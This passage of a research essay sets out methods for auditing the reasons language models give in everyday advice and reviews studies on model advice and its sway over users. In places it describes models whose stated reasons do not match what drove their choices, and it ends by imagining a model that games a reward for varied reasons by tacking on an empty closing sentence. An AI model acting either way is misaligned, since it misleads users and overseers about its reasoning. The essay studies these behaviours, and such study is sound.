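Uncorrected machine codes are risky even when the coder is good. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates that studies using strong models of the time as coders had about a one-in-three chance of reaching a wrong conclusion. The risk was no lower on tasks where human coders agreed well. By choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the false hypotheses.

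The simplest alternative to the sensitivity and specificity formula is to measure the machine's error in a random sample and adjust the overall share by that amount. Suppose the machine marks 40% of all passages from a model as industrial. In a random sample of 300, it marks 41%, while people mark 28%. The estimate is 40 + (28 − 41), or 27%. Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. A refined version gives the machine codes less weight when they are poor. In Fiedler's tests, that version was the most dependable, although for one judge it put Gemma 14.9 points ahead in biology, about three times the true difference.

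Lee and colleagues show that the simple adjustment becomes biased if the human-coded sample has a different mix of codes from the rest. This would happen if an auditor added passages with rare orders to the sample. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity still works in that case, as long as the coder is as accurate on the added passages as on the others.

Another solution is to weight the passages. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces *design-based supervised learning*, which requires the auditor to know each passage's chance of being selected for human coding. If a passage had a one-in-ten chance, the difference between its human code and the machine-based prediction counts ten times. Poor machine codes make the result less precise but don't bias it, whereas wrong human codes can, and human coders often disagree about orders of worth.

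*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the method to this situation. A machine codes everything, two people code a random sample, and an expert decides some of the cases in that sample. The method uses the expert's decisions to correct the two coders' codes, then uses the corrected codes to correct the machine's. In simulations with 50,000 items, people coded 10%, and the expert reviewed between a tenth and a quarter of those. The typical error was 10–17% smaller than when the correction used only the expert's decisions, as long as the two coders' codes contained useful information. The expert can concentrate on disagreements but must also review some cases where the coders agreed. The method treats whatever the expert would decide as the true code, so it can't establish whether "that skill is going to waste" is really industrial.

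Human codes sometimes give a more precise result when used directly than when used to correct a machine's codes. Lee and colleagues found this when they tested seven machine judges on pairs of chatbot answers. An auditor with a few hundred human codes should calculate the interval both ways and see which is narrower.

### A decision rule

Before collecting any replies, the auditor should write down the comparison set, the counting rule, the codes to test and the smallest gap to call a skew. Ten percentage points is a reasonable choice for common codes but much too large for rare ones.

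The auditor next checks that the method finds no gap where none exists. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this while studying how training on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the expected 5% error rate. An auditor can run the same check on two sets of replies from one model and on two random halves of the human advisers. If many more than one in 20 of these comparisons show a difference, the intervals are too narrow.

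The auditor should also report the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect. Kaplan defines this as 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of detection. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan's smallest detectable change was about 3 points when nearly all of a model's answers fell into one category, and 6.5 to 11 points when the answers were more mixed. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

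Testing 11 codes with a 5% error rate for each gives a 43% chance of at least one false skew if the tests are independent. Holm's procedure corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/11, the next below 0.05/10, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the procedure to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. A single measure of the difference between two profiles, such as the Jensen-Shannon distance, would need only one test but wouldn't show which codes were responsible.

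For each code, the auditor can then report the first of these verdicts that applies to the corrected gap:

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval, adjusted for the number of codes, lies entirely beyond 10 points, and the gap has the same direction under nearly every wording and with every machine coder | Skewed relative to the named comparison set |
| The 90% interval lies entirely between −10 and +10 points | No skew of 10 points or more |
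| The 95% interval excludes zero | A possible difference of uncertain size |
| Anything else | Undecided; report the smallest detectable gap |

A skew that appears only under the loose coding rule should carry that label.

Suppose the auditor of the invented case had planned to test only the industrial code. If the machine coder is equally accurate on both kinds of text, the gap is 31 points, with an interval from about 12 to 49 points that accounts for the grouping by question but assumes no gain from pairing. The auditor would then judge the model skewed relative to the human advice, provided the direction holds across wordings and coders. If the coder's specificity on the model's text is only 0.75, the gap is 20 points, the interval runs from about −2 to 41, and the verdict is "undecided". The raw shares are 40% and 20% in both cases, so an auditor who never had people code the model's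 replies couldn't know which verdict was right.

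## What studies have found about the reasons models give

No published study appears to have coded a model's advice by orders of worth. The nearest use of the theory is a qualitative analysis of the rules on generative AI at Ivy League universities, top British universities and leading academic publishers. Civic arguments dominated in both sectors, with an emphasis on integrity and accountability. Universities were more willing than publishers to argue from efficiency (an industrial reason) and the need to adapt (a project-based one). They also let individual teachers decide whether to permit some uses, which preserves a domestic kind of authority. Publishers accepted AI for technical tasks but not as an author.

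Researchers can evidently find the orders of worth in recent writing about AI. But that analysis is about institutions, and an institution defending its rules in public is close to the situation Boltanski and Thévenot had in mind. It provides no evidence of what a chatbot would tell the 34-year-old in the bakery.

Some tests judge models by their reasons, using other categories. In *Conscience conflict?*, Hota and Jokinen give models six high-stakes dilemmas, each with three possible decisions, and annotate the models' justifications. MINT Lab's review of the field, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes MoReBench, which has 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria written by experts and moves away from scoring the final decision.

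The best evidence on everyday problems comes from Reddit posts, real conversations with Claude and a survey of ordinary tasks. The researchers recorded words, values, themes or choices, so each result has to be interpreted in terms of orders of worth, and this interpretation is often the weakest step.

### Advice about leaving a partner

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the study closest to an audit of default advice. It uses 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe problems with partners. Each post had at least one reply of 200 characters or more with a score of five or higher. Van Nuenen gave four models only the text of each post and compared their responses with the highest-voted of these human replies. The models were cheap rather than the most capable available: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's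 Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2.

The main measure is a *leave ratio*, the number of words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run" divided by the total number of those words and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "compromise". The human comments had a ratio of 0.58, and the models' ratios ranged from 0.20 to 0.40. On 153 posts, many of them about controlling behaviour or infidelity, at least 70% of the qualifying comments used leaving language. On those posts, the top comments had a ratio of 0.87, and the models' ratios ranged from 0.34 to 0.57, averaging about half the human figure.

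The ratio measures the share of leaving words among all leaving and staying words, so it doesn't show that models recommend exit at roughly half the human rate, as Van Nuenen describes it. For example, "Leave him, stay with a friend and communicate through a lawyer" recommends leaving but scores 0.33, because "leave" is a leaving word while "stay" and "communicate" are staying words. "In the long run" also contains a leaving word, "run". A reply that discusses both options at length will score near the middle whatever it recommends.

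A human check gives the measure some support. Two coders compared 50 pairs of human and model replies and judged which was more certain, more in favour of leaving and more therapeutic. In all 20 cases where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more. However, they often disagreed about whether a difference was large enough to count, and comparing pairs can't confirm the size of the ratio. It is fairly safe to conclude that these models pushed less towards leaving than the top comments did, but less safe to conclude that they pushed towards it half as often.

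Van Nuenen argues that there is a limit to how directive the models get, however clear the case, because the gap was widest where the forum was most certain. The averages can also be read more mildly. The four models averaged 0.30 across all posts, which is 51% of the human ratio, and 0.46 on the high-consensus posts, which is 53%. Both the models' ratio and the human one rose by about half, so the models did respond to clearer cases, and the gap grew in points because both numbers were larger. The selection of posts also contributed, because Van Nuenen chose those 153 posts for the language about leaving in their comments, which made a high human ratio very likely.

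Another result supports van Nuenen better. When asked only to classify posts, all four models put 891 of them in categories that involve harm. On those posts, the models' leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top comments, so a failure to notice harm doesn't explain much of the gap.

The study's other main result is the ratio of phrases that permit an action, such as "you can leave" or "you don't owe", to phrases that affirm or comfort, such as "you deserve better" or "that sounds really hard". The human comments had about five permitting phrases for every comforting one, while the models' responses had about one for every four comforting ones.

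This reversal doesn't prove that models withhold permission. The models expressed empathy at more than 100 times the human rate, which could reverse the ratio even if they gave permission as often as humans did. For example, if 100 human comments contain 100 permitting phrases and 20 comforting ones, and 100 model replies contain 100 permitting phrases and 400 comforting ones, the ratio of permitting to comforting phrases is 5:1 for humans and 1:4 for models. The two coders didn't check this measure, either.

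The human advice in the comparison is also unusual, because voters on the forum favour bluntness and certainty. A top comment is probably harsher than what a friend or sister would say. Van Nuenen chose the forum for its concentrated norms, and warns that the results show how far models are from one extreme rather than from typical human advice. A model could recommend break-ups much less often than Reddit does and still recommend them more often than a marriage counsellor would.

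Most of these measures concern the recommendation and its tone, so they provide little information about orders of worth. In one post, a husband monitors his wife's phone and times her trips to the grocery store. In the top comment, a user tells her that she is allowed to have friends and doesn't need his permission to live her life. A coder could treat that as a right everyone has (civic) or as her own freedom to choose (autonomy). GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested couples counselling. Under the codebook's rules, calling her frustration understandable gives no reason for any option, and suggesting counselling is a recommendation. The largest difference between the two replies might be that the comment contains reasons and the model's reply contains hardly any. A profile calculated only from shares of reasons would miss that difference.

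A smaller experiment suggests that some of these differences are defaults that a prompt can change. Van Nuenen asked the models to answer 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between the models and the forum shrank by 38% for language about leaving and by 48% for hedging, but grew by 77% for permission. The instruction brought the models closer to the forum's bluntness but did not make them give more permission relative to comfort.

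### Well-being, care and autonomy

The models' most visible habit in the same data is their use of therapeutic vocabulary. Words such as "boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth" appeared 2.4 times per 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in the human comments, and between 4.7 and 11.0 times in the models' replies. People used these words on some topics and hardly at all on others, while the models used them fairly evenly across topics. When a poster asked about splitting the rent with a partner who earned more, the top commenter proposed dividing it by income, while a model's reply recommended that the poster honour "boundaries around financial security".

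If that reply gives a reason, the reason falls under the codebook's "care or well-being" category, which is not part of any order. But much therapeutic language gives no reason. "See a therapist" is a recommendation, and "your feelings are valid" supports neither paying half the rent nor paying less. Coders who follow the codebook would leave both out of the profile, so a model could use therapeutic language in every reply and still have an ordinary share of well-being reasons.

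Russo and colleagues provide better evidence because they analyzed the models' reasons directly. They took 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, they had ten models give a judgment and a rationale as many times as people had commented. An automatic system extracted the values in each rationale, and they sorted these into 60 groups. The figures below are shares of all value mentions.

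| Value | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| These three together | 45.9% | 11.6% |
| Justice | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| Each group's ten most common values | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Autonomy, care and well-being are also the three tags in the codebook's "care or well-being" category, but the labels probably don't mean the same thing in both schemes. If they did, almost half of the models' reasons would belong to no order of worth. For example, one of the dilemmas is whether it's okay not to pay for a brother's graduate school. A system that extracts values might label "You have no obligation to pay" as autonomy, but a coder using the codebook would record the rejection of a family duty, which counts as domestic.

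The comparison with people has problems as well. The models responded to GPT-4o-mini's retellings of the posts, while the human commenters responded to the originals. Retelling a quarrel in more abstract terms may remove the odd details that lead people to mention convenience or a child's welfare. The human rationales also came from many people, with about 32 comments per dilemma, and one person answering 32 times would presumably use a much narrower range of values. The extraction system may also more easily assign a model's tidy prose to a common value than a sarcastic comment.

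Within a single dilemma, people and models differ less than the headline result suggests. Russo and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.57 for people's values and 0.46 for models' values, on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1 stands for 60 equally common values, these averages are equivalent to about 10 and 7 equally common values. When the researchers prompted the models with sets of values sampled from human rationales, the share of the ten most common values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. The models can therefore give a wider range of reasons than they do by default.

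An earlier study seems to conflict with this finding. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, to assign blame in 10,826 posts from the same kind of forum and explain each verdict in a paragraph. The models' explanations appealed to feelings less often than Reddit's top comments did.

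The two findings may be compatible. The seven models were older, and a model that has to decide who is to blame isn't comforting anyone. Soothing a user's feelings is also different from treating somebody's feelings as a reason, and models could easily do more of the first and less of the second. Counting words would mix the two together, which is a good argument for coding reasons instead.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) sampled 700,000 real conversations with Claude in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for interpretation rather than mainly facts. They then had Claude models label the values in Claude's replies. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" were especially characteristic of relationship advice.

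The researchers identified the values associated with each kind of task by comparing how often a value appeared in that task with how often it would appear if values and tasks were unrelated. A label can stand out on this measure and still be uncommon, so the result doesn't establish that most relationship advice from Claude mentioned boundaries. The label is also hard to interpret. A boundary can protect someone's health or their freedom, and "set a boundary with your mother" may imply that her claims on the user shouldn't count. In the bakery case, that would mean rejecting the domestic order and presenting the rejection as self-care.

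Individual freedom may have been a prominent theme in model output even before developers began tuning models on human preferences. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise texts from several cultures, as they report in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026). The model recast Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a matter of immigration control. The researchers deliberately chose texts with clear, culture-specific commitments, and they tested summaries rather than advice. Still, the example is a reason for caution with the codebook's "echoed" field, because a model can replace a reason given in the prompt instead of repeating it.

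### Whether helpfulness is an industrial reason

Across all the conversations in *Values in the Wild*, the most common labels described competent service.

| Label | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% |
| Technical excellence | 6.1% |

Huang and colleagues counted any value that a reply stated or demonstrated, including in how it handled the request. This list therefore does not necessarily show models appealing to the industrial order, in which experts are worthy and worth is measured by reliable performance. For example, a reply about a father's illness could be clear and thorough while its only reason for staying in the bakery was what a child owes a parent. The labels on the list would describe the model's work, even though an auditor using the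 codebook would record the reason as domestic.

Many of the conversations weren't about advice. The sample included marketing copy, fiction and job applications, where "professionalism" may just be the tone the user wanted. In another of the researchers' examples, which is closer to advice, a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them. A suggestion to reshape the role would count as "personal agency", and a suggestion to treat it as a chance to learn would count as "professional growth". Under the codebook's strict rule, the first would probably be about autonomy and the second prudential, with the tag "competence". Neither suggestion treats efficiency as a standard for ranking people or jobs.

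Using Claude to label the values could have inflated these numbers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasises helpfulness. Human reviewers judged that the extracted values accurately represented the conversations 98.8% of the time. This suggests that few labels were wrong, but "helpfulness" fits nearly any cooperative reply, so even an accurate label can tell an auditor very little.

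The researchers found 3,307 different values, three-quarters of which appeared in less than 0.04% of cases. "Filial piety" was among the rare ones. An auditor can't conclude from this that Claude seldom argues from family duty, because the same idea could appear under labels such as "family bonds" or "respect for elders", and few users asked about their parents. A fixed codebook would at least group those labels together.

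Better evidence that models default to industrial or prudential reasons would have to come from studies of the advice they give. Chen and colleagues found that models favour growth in career dilemmas, which is relevant, but personal growth could be an inspired reason, a project-based one or merely something useful to the user. No study published so far distinguishes between these reasons.

### Fairness, family duty and price

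Sachdeva and van Nuenen also studied reasons that look more like orders of worth, using six themes that earlier researchers had found in the forum's posts: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, relational obligation and social norms. Most models appealed to fairness more often than Redditors did. Harm was the models' most common theme, and they tended to mention feelings and relational obligations less often than these came up in the posts.

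An appeal to fairness could belong to the civic, market or industrial order, as with a "fair" salary. A low share of relational obligation seems to point more clearly to a small role for the domestic order, although PaLM 2 relied on relational obligation more than the other six models did.

One post shows how much a theme can hide. An 18-year-old woman with social anxiety asked a sibling to buy her emergency contraception because buying it herself would mean speaking to a shop assistant. The sibling refused and told her to do it herself. Claude Haiku sided with the sibling and wrote that there was no obligation to "enable her avoidance", and that facing her fears would make her more independent. Llama 2 criticised the sibling for lacking empathy. The top comment on Reddit pointed out that the risk of an unwanted pregnancy made this a terrible time to teach her confidence, and hardly discussed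 principles.

Haiku's reply discusses a relational obligation but denies that it exists, so a classifier that only detects themes could miscount it. Under the codebook, the reply would count as a rejected domestic reason and an endorsed reason about the sister's well-being. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also trained their classifiers on posts describing dilemmas, then applied them to explanations of verdicts after reviewing about 100 predictions. This gives little support for comparing a model's formal paragraph with a Reddit user's informal comment.

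Differences in verdicts also make the reasons harder to compare. Redditors blamed only the poster in 17% of cases, while Llama 2 did so in 79%. The reasons varied with the verdicts. GPT-4, for example, cleared the poster 15% more often when it invoked fairness. If models and people reach different verdicts, they will give different reasons even if they draw on the same set of reasons. Auditors should therefore also compare reasons among replies that make the same recommendation.

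Models may also default to the cheaper option. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) gave 30 small tasks to 100 American crowdworkers and to six models available in 2024, including older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They ran each model 100 times per task. One task offered a choice between a fruit basket from a chain store and one from a farmers' market that cost 11% more. Three-quarters of the people chose the farmers' market, but most of the models rarely did.

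The study infers values from choices, but the choice fits too many reasons to show which value was behind it. A preference for the cheaper basket could reflect a default towards price. People may have chosen the farmers' market to support local growers, to avoid long-distance transport or because they expected better fruit. They may also have picked the answer that looked generous, since they were filling in a survey rather than spending their own money. Choosing the chain store could be thrift, which is a prudential reason.

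The study-group task is just as ambiguous. People and GPT-4o often spread the strongest students across the groups, while the other five models grouped students by apparent ability. Equality (civic) or getting the best results from the class (industrial) could justify either choice.

All six models differed significantly from the crowdworkers on 21 of the 30 tasks. Some of these differences may come from models always making the choice that most people made. For example, a quarter of the crowdworkers didn't buy from the farmers' market, so a model that bought there every time would have differed significantly from them. The models also differed significantly from one another on 27 tasks, so a single default is unlikely to explain the choices of all six.

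### Candidate defaults

The evidence for a default is strongest for reasons about well-being and autonomy, where word counts, value labels and characteristic topics give roughly similar results. It is weak for an industrial default and indirect for family duty. None of these studies tested the most capable current models, so an audit should treat every row of this table as a hypothesis.

| Candidate default | Evidence so far | What would refute it |
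|---|---|---|
| Reasons about well-being, care and autonomy, outside every order | Russo and colleagues found 46% of value mentions in models' rationales and 12% in people's; van Nuenen found two to five times as much therapeutic vocabulary | Human coders, applying the same codebook to both, find no larger share in models' advice than in human advice on identically worded questions |
| Comfort in place of reasons to act | Van Nuenen found about one permitting phrase for every four comforting ones, against 5:1 on Reddit | Models' replies contain as many endorsed reasons for a definite option as advice from people who aren't competing for votes |
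| A narrow range of reasons | Russo and colleagues found that ten values made up 82% of models' mentions and 35% of people's | One model's repeated answers are as varied as one person's answers to the same questions, or capable current models match the crowd |
| Industrial reasons | Service labels such as "professionalism" dominate in Huang and colleagues' *Values in the Wild*; Chen and colleagues found a preference for growth | Under the strict rule, few passages treat efficiency or expertise as a measure of worth |
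| Fairness, possibly civic | Sachdeva and van Nuenen found more appeals to fairness in most models than among Redditors | The difference disappears when the prompt doesn't ask who is to blame, or most of the passages turn out to concern price, output or personal ties |
| Playing down family duty | Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that models tended to underuse relational obligation; "healthy boundaries" is characteristic of Claude's relationship advice | Models endorse domestic reasons as often as the comparison set does and reject them no more often |
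| Price ahead of local ties | Arunasalam and colleagues found that most models rarely paid extra for the farmers' market | When models explain such choices in free advice, they seldom cite price, or cite it only as a saving for the user |

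## What a skewed repertoire implies

Suppose an audit confirmed one of these defaults and found that a model brings up the user's well-being and freedom far more often than human advisers do on the same questions. That profile alone wouldn't justify the reactions some people would have, such as concluding that the model values freedom above family, worrying about its influence on users, or wanting the developer to correct it.

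### Stated reasons and the model's values

The reasons in a reply may have little to do with what led the model to its recommendation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this mismatch in 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models gave more than 600 replies to six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug his dying wife needs. Each model answered each dilemma several times under three kinds of prompt, one of which asked it to respond as a moral philosopher.

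Machine coders sorted the replies by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stages 1 and 2 concern punishment and self-interest, stages 3 and 4 social expectations and rules, and stages 5 and 6 abstract principles. The models reasoned at stage 5 or 6 in 86% of replies. Only about 20% of people reason at those stages, and around half reason at stage 4. The average stage ranged only from 5.20 to 5.61 across the three kinds of prompt. Kasat and colleagues suggest that this is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without developing mature moral reasoning.

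Kasat and colleagues also compared the models' reasons with their choices. The two were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so most models' choices broadly fitted their reasons. But some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave stage 5 or 6 reasons while choosing actions that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4.

This mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. Someone can defend stealing the drug or leaving it alone at any stage, just as any order of worth can support leaving the bakery or staying. The high stages may also be partly an artefact of training. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, training rewards answers about rights and dignity, and Kohlberg defined his top stages in similar terms. The models used as coders had the same kind of training, and Kasat and colleagues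 leave checks against human coders to future work.

Even so, it gives a good reason not to treat a profile as a description of a model's values. If models of very different sizes all use principled language regardless of the dilemma, frequent appeals to well-being could also be a learned style. Kasat and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what determined their answers.

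An auditor can learn more by changing the facts. If a model says to take the logistics job because it pays better, the auditor can ask again, adding that the parents have matched the salary. If the model recommended leaving in nine out of ten replies before the change and still does afterwards, the recommendation didn't depend on the pay, although the pay could have been one of several sufficient reasons. If the number falls to three, the pay clearly mattered.

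Without such a test, a profile shows only what kinds of reasons the model writes, and in what proportions, when asked these questions in this setting.

### Whether the reasons matter to users

A skew could matter even if it reveals nothing about the model's values, because users read the output either way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its recommendation. The researchers measured 121 participants' values with Schwartz's questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask.

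In one dilemma, the user can go to a friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. The table shows what the advisers told participants who ranked benevolence above achievement. The last column covers all eight dilemmas.

| What the adviser shared with the participant | Recommendation | Reason | Share of selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
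| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

Simply liking one's own reasons can't explain this result. When two advisers both made the recommendation that fitted the participant's values, the one that also gave matching reasons was only 1.9 percentage points ahead, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people may ask for advice to consider alternatives, and may welcome one that starts from what they care about.

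A less flattering explanation is that some participants may have wanted to stay home all along and preferred the third adviser because it gave them a caring reason to do so. The researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire, whose scores predict people's choices only loosely, and never asked what the participant would do. The preference for this adviser was stronger in dilemmas that set concern for others against personal success, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

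Participants then considered the same three advisers for new tasks, such as dealing with an apology or screening job candidates. They refused all of them in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The tasks for consulting and acting were identical, so the rise from 12% to 38% is fairly convincing evidence that people are reluctant to delegate, although every choice was hypothetical. The preference for the adviser that shared only the participant's reasons also disappeared. People may enjoy reading an argument based on their own values but not trust the adviser that made it to act for them.

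### Whether the reasons change what people think

Liking an adviser's reasons is different from being influenced by them. *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found early on that ChatGPT could sway people's moral judgments even when they knew a chatbot was advising them, and that they underestimated its influence. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reported two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, though it swayed some decisions less, particularly those based on negative emotions.

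Later experiments separated the recommendation from the argument for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others. When ChatGPT argued for pushing, 70% thought pushing was right, compared with 27% when it argued against. Deleting the argument and leaving only the recommendation made no detectable difference, with figures of 77% and 23%.

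*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports a similar result with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who would pay $300. In the last of three experiments, 663 people judged a dilemma, exchanged messages with an AI adviser, read its recommendation to take the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again.

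- With no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the problem, the recommendation moved judgments about 7 points towards selfishness on a 100-point scale.
- Sensible reasons brought no significant further change.
- Absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated, moved judgments about 7 points the other way.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it, without being persuaded by its reasons. If so, auditing a model's recommendations may be more important than auditing its reasons, at least for predicting what people decide. Advice justified by family duty might be no more persuasive than advice justified by pay.

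However, neither experiment compared two kinds of sensible reason. An average can also hide opposite reactions, with some people drawn to an appeal to the market price and others put off by it. And a judgment about the laptop doesn't show which reason the participant would later give the uncle. To find out whether people adopt a model's repertoire, researchers would have to collect and code the reasons people write themselves, before and after using the model.

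The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research by Simon Myers and Jim Everett in which people trusted AI advisers less when the advisers used utilitarian reasoning. But advice can be just as influential when people trust its source less. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants considered a human philosopher more trustworthy than ChatGPT, yet the same advice influenced them equally whether it was attributed to the philosopher or to ChatGPT.

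A chatbot told to persuade may have more lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the immorality of scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Low ratings averaged 3.2 before the conversation, 4.4 after it and 4.7 two weeks later. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0.

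Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, so drift could explain the change in ratings. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this out. Their control scenarios provide little evidence either way, because those ratings averaged 5.4 to begin with, so upward and downward drift would largely have cancelled out. Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to change their users' morals.

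The best evidence that people act on ordinary advice comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In a sample of 2,302 UK residents, some people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, so a model's recommendation about a family bakery could well affect what someone does.

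### One repertoire in millions of conversations

A popular model can give the same kind of reason to everyone who asks, whereas an uncle who talks only about money influences a few nephews and nieces. Anthropic makes a related point about independent action in its guidelines for Claude, warning that errors can be "duplicated across conversations". Chen and colleagues call the feared outcome *value homogenization*, in which AI systems reinforce dominant ways of judging and marginalise others. According to van Nuenen, an adviser's stance also affects which courses of action people come to think possible.

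The argument requires that models draw on a narrow repertoire, that different models share it, that people therefore hear fewer kinds of reasons overall, and that the reasons they stop hearing lose influence over them. Studies so far offer some support for the first two claims but hardly any for the others. If the argument is right, the harm would probably be greatest on contested questions. Russo and colleagues found that models' judgments matched people's where most people agreed, but failed to reflect the range of views where people were divided.

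A model with a narrow repertoire can reduce or increase the variety of reasons people hear, depending on whether it replaces their other advisers or adds to them. Suppose human advisers mention family duty in 30% of conversations about leaving a family business, and a model does so in 5% (these numbers are invented). If half of the people with this problem ask only the model and the rest ask only a person, the share who hear about family duty falls from 30% to 17.5%. If that half asks both the model and a person, and the two advisers' reasons are independent, the share instead rises slightly, to about 32%.

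People who ask an AI for advice may change how many other people they consult. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. They found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people.

A model could widen the range of reasons some users consider even if it narrows the range across society. Someone whose relatives all talk about duty may first hear the idea of a calling from a chatbot. If millions of others hear the same three or four kinds of reason from it, each may have more reasons to consider than before, while their reasons become more alike.

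Another reply is that some situations call for only one order. A user who asks which of two ovens will bake more evenly needs an answer from the industrial order, and nobody is worse off if the model leaves out tradition. Boltanski and Thévenot's theory supports this, since it ties standards to situations. Comparing the model with human advice only partly accounts for this, since people can also misjudge what a situation calls for.

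A shared repertoire might also help people agree. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a ranking of preferences records what people choose but not why. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the opposite, the rankings look like a difference in taste. Once the first group explains that free speech helps people find the truth, and the second that harmful speech threatens people's safety, they can debate these reasons and may be able to reconcile their positions. People who have learned to argue in the same terms could find this easier.

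This argument supports a common repertoire but gives little support for a narrow one. On Boltanski and Thévenot's account, people already share several orders and can move between them. A repertoire of mostly personal well-being and choice might even make agreement harder. If the 34-year-old tells the parents "I have to do what is right for me," they have no standard to appeal to in reply. If the 34-year-old says "My skills are going to waste here," they can try to show that the bakery needs those skills.

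### Correcting a skew

To correct a skew, a developer could balance the reasons in every reply, ask users what matters to them, match the advice to their values, or tell them about the default. The replies in the table are invented.

| Remedy | What the person in the bakery might read |
|---|---|
| Balancing | "The job pays better and would use your planning skills. But your parents may be counting on you, and your regular customers would lose their bakery." |
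| Asking | "Who else does this decision affect, and what do you think you owe them?" |
| Matching | "You have told me that family comes first, so consider which choice would let you do more for your parents." |
| Disclosing | "My career advice tends to stress personal goals. I can also go through the reasons your family might give." |

Balancing a model's reasons requires no information about the user, and Russo and colleagues showed that prompts can widen the range of reasons a model gives. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should already represent several perspectives on political and social topics where there is no moral consensus, but it doesn't have to meet a quota of reasons in every answer. Applied mechanically, balancing would do harm, for example by adding a paragraph on marital loyalty to advice for a woman whose husband monitors her phone and times her shopping trips.

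Balance is also easy to fake once a developer trains a model to improve its profile. Suppose a reply argues for leaving with three prudential reasons and one industrial reason. The developer rewards variety, so the model learns to add a closing sentence: "Tradition, fairness to the staff, your calling and your good name all matter too." Coders following the codebook might record four more endorsed reasons. The prudential share would then fall from 75% to 37.5%, and the effective number of categories would rise from 1.8 to 5.3, even though the recommendation and the argument for it had not changed.

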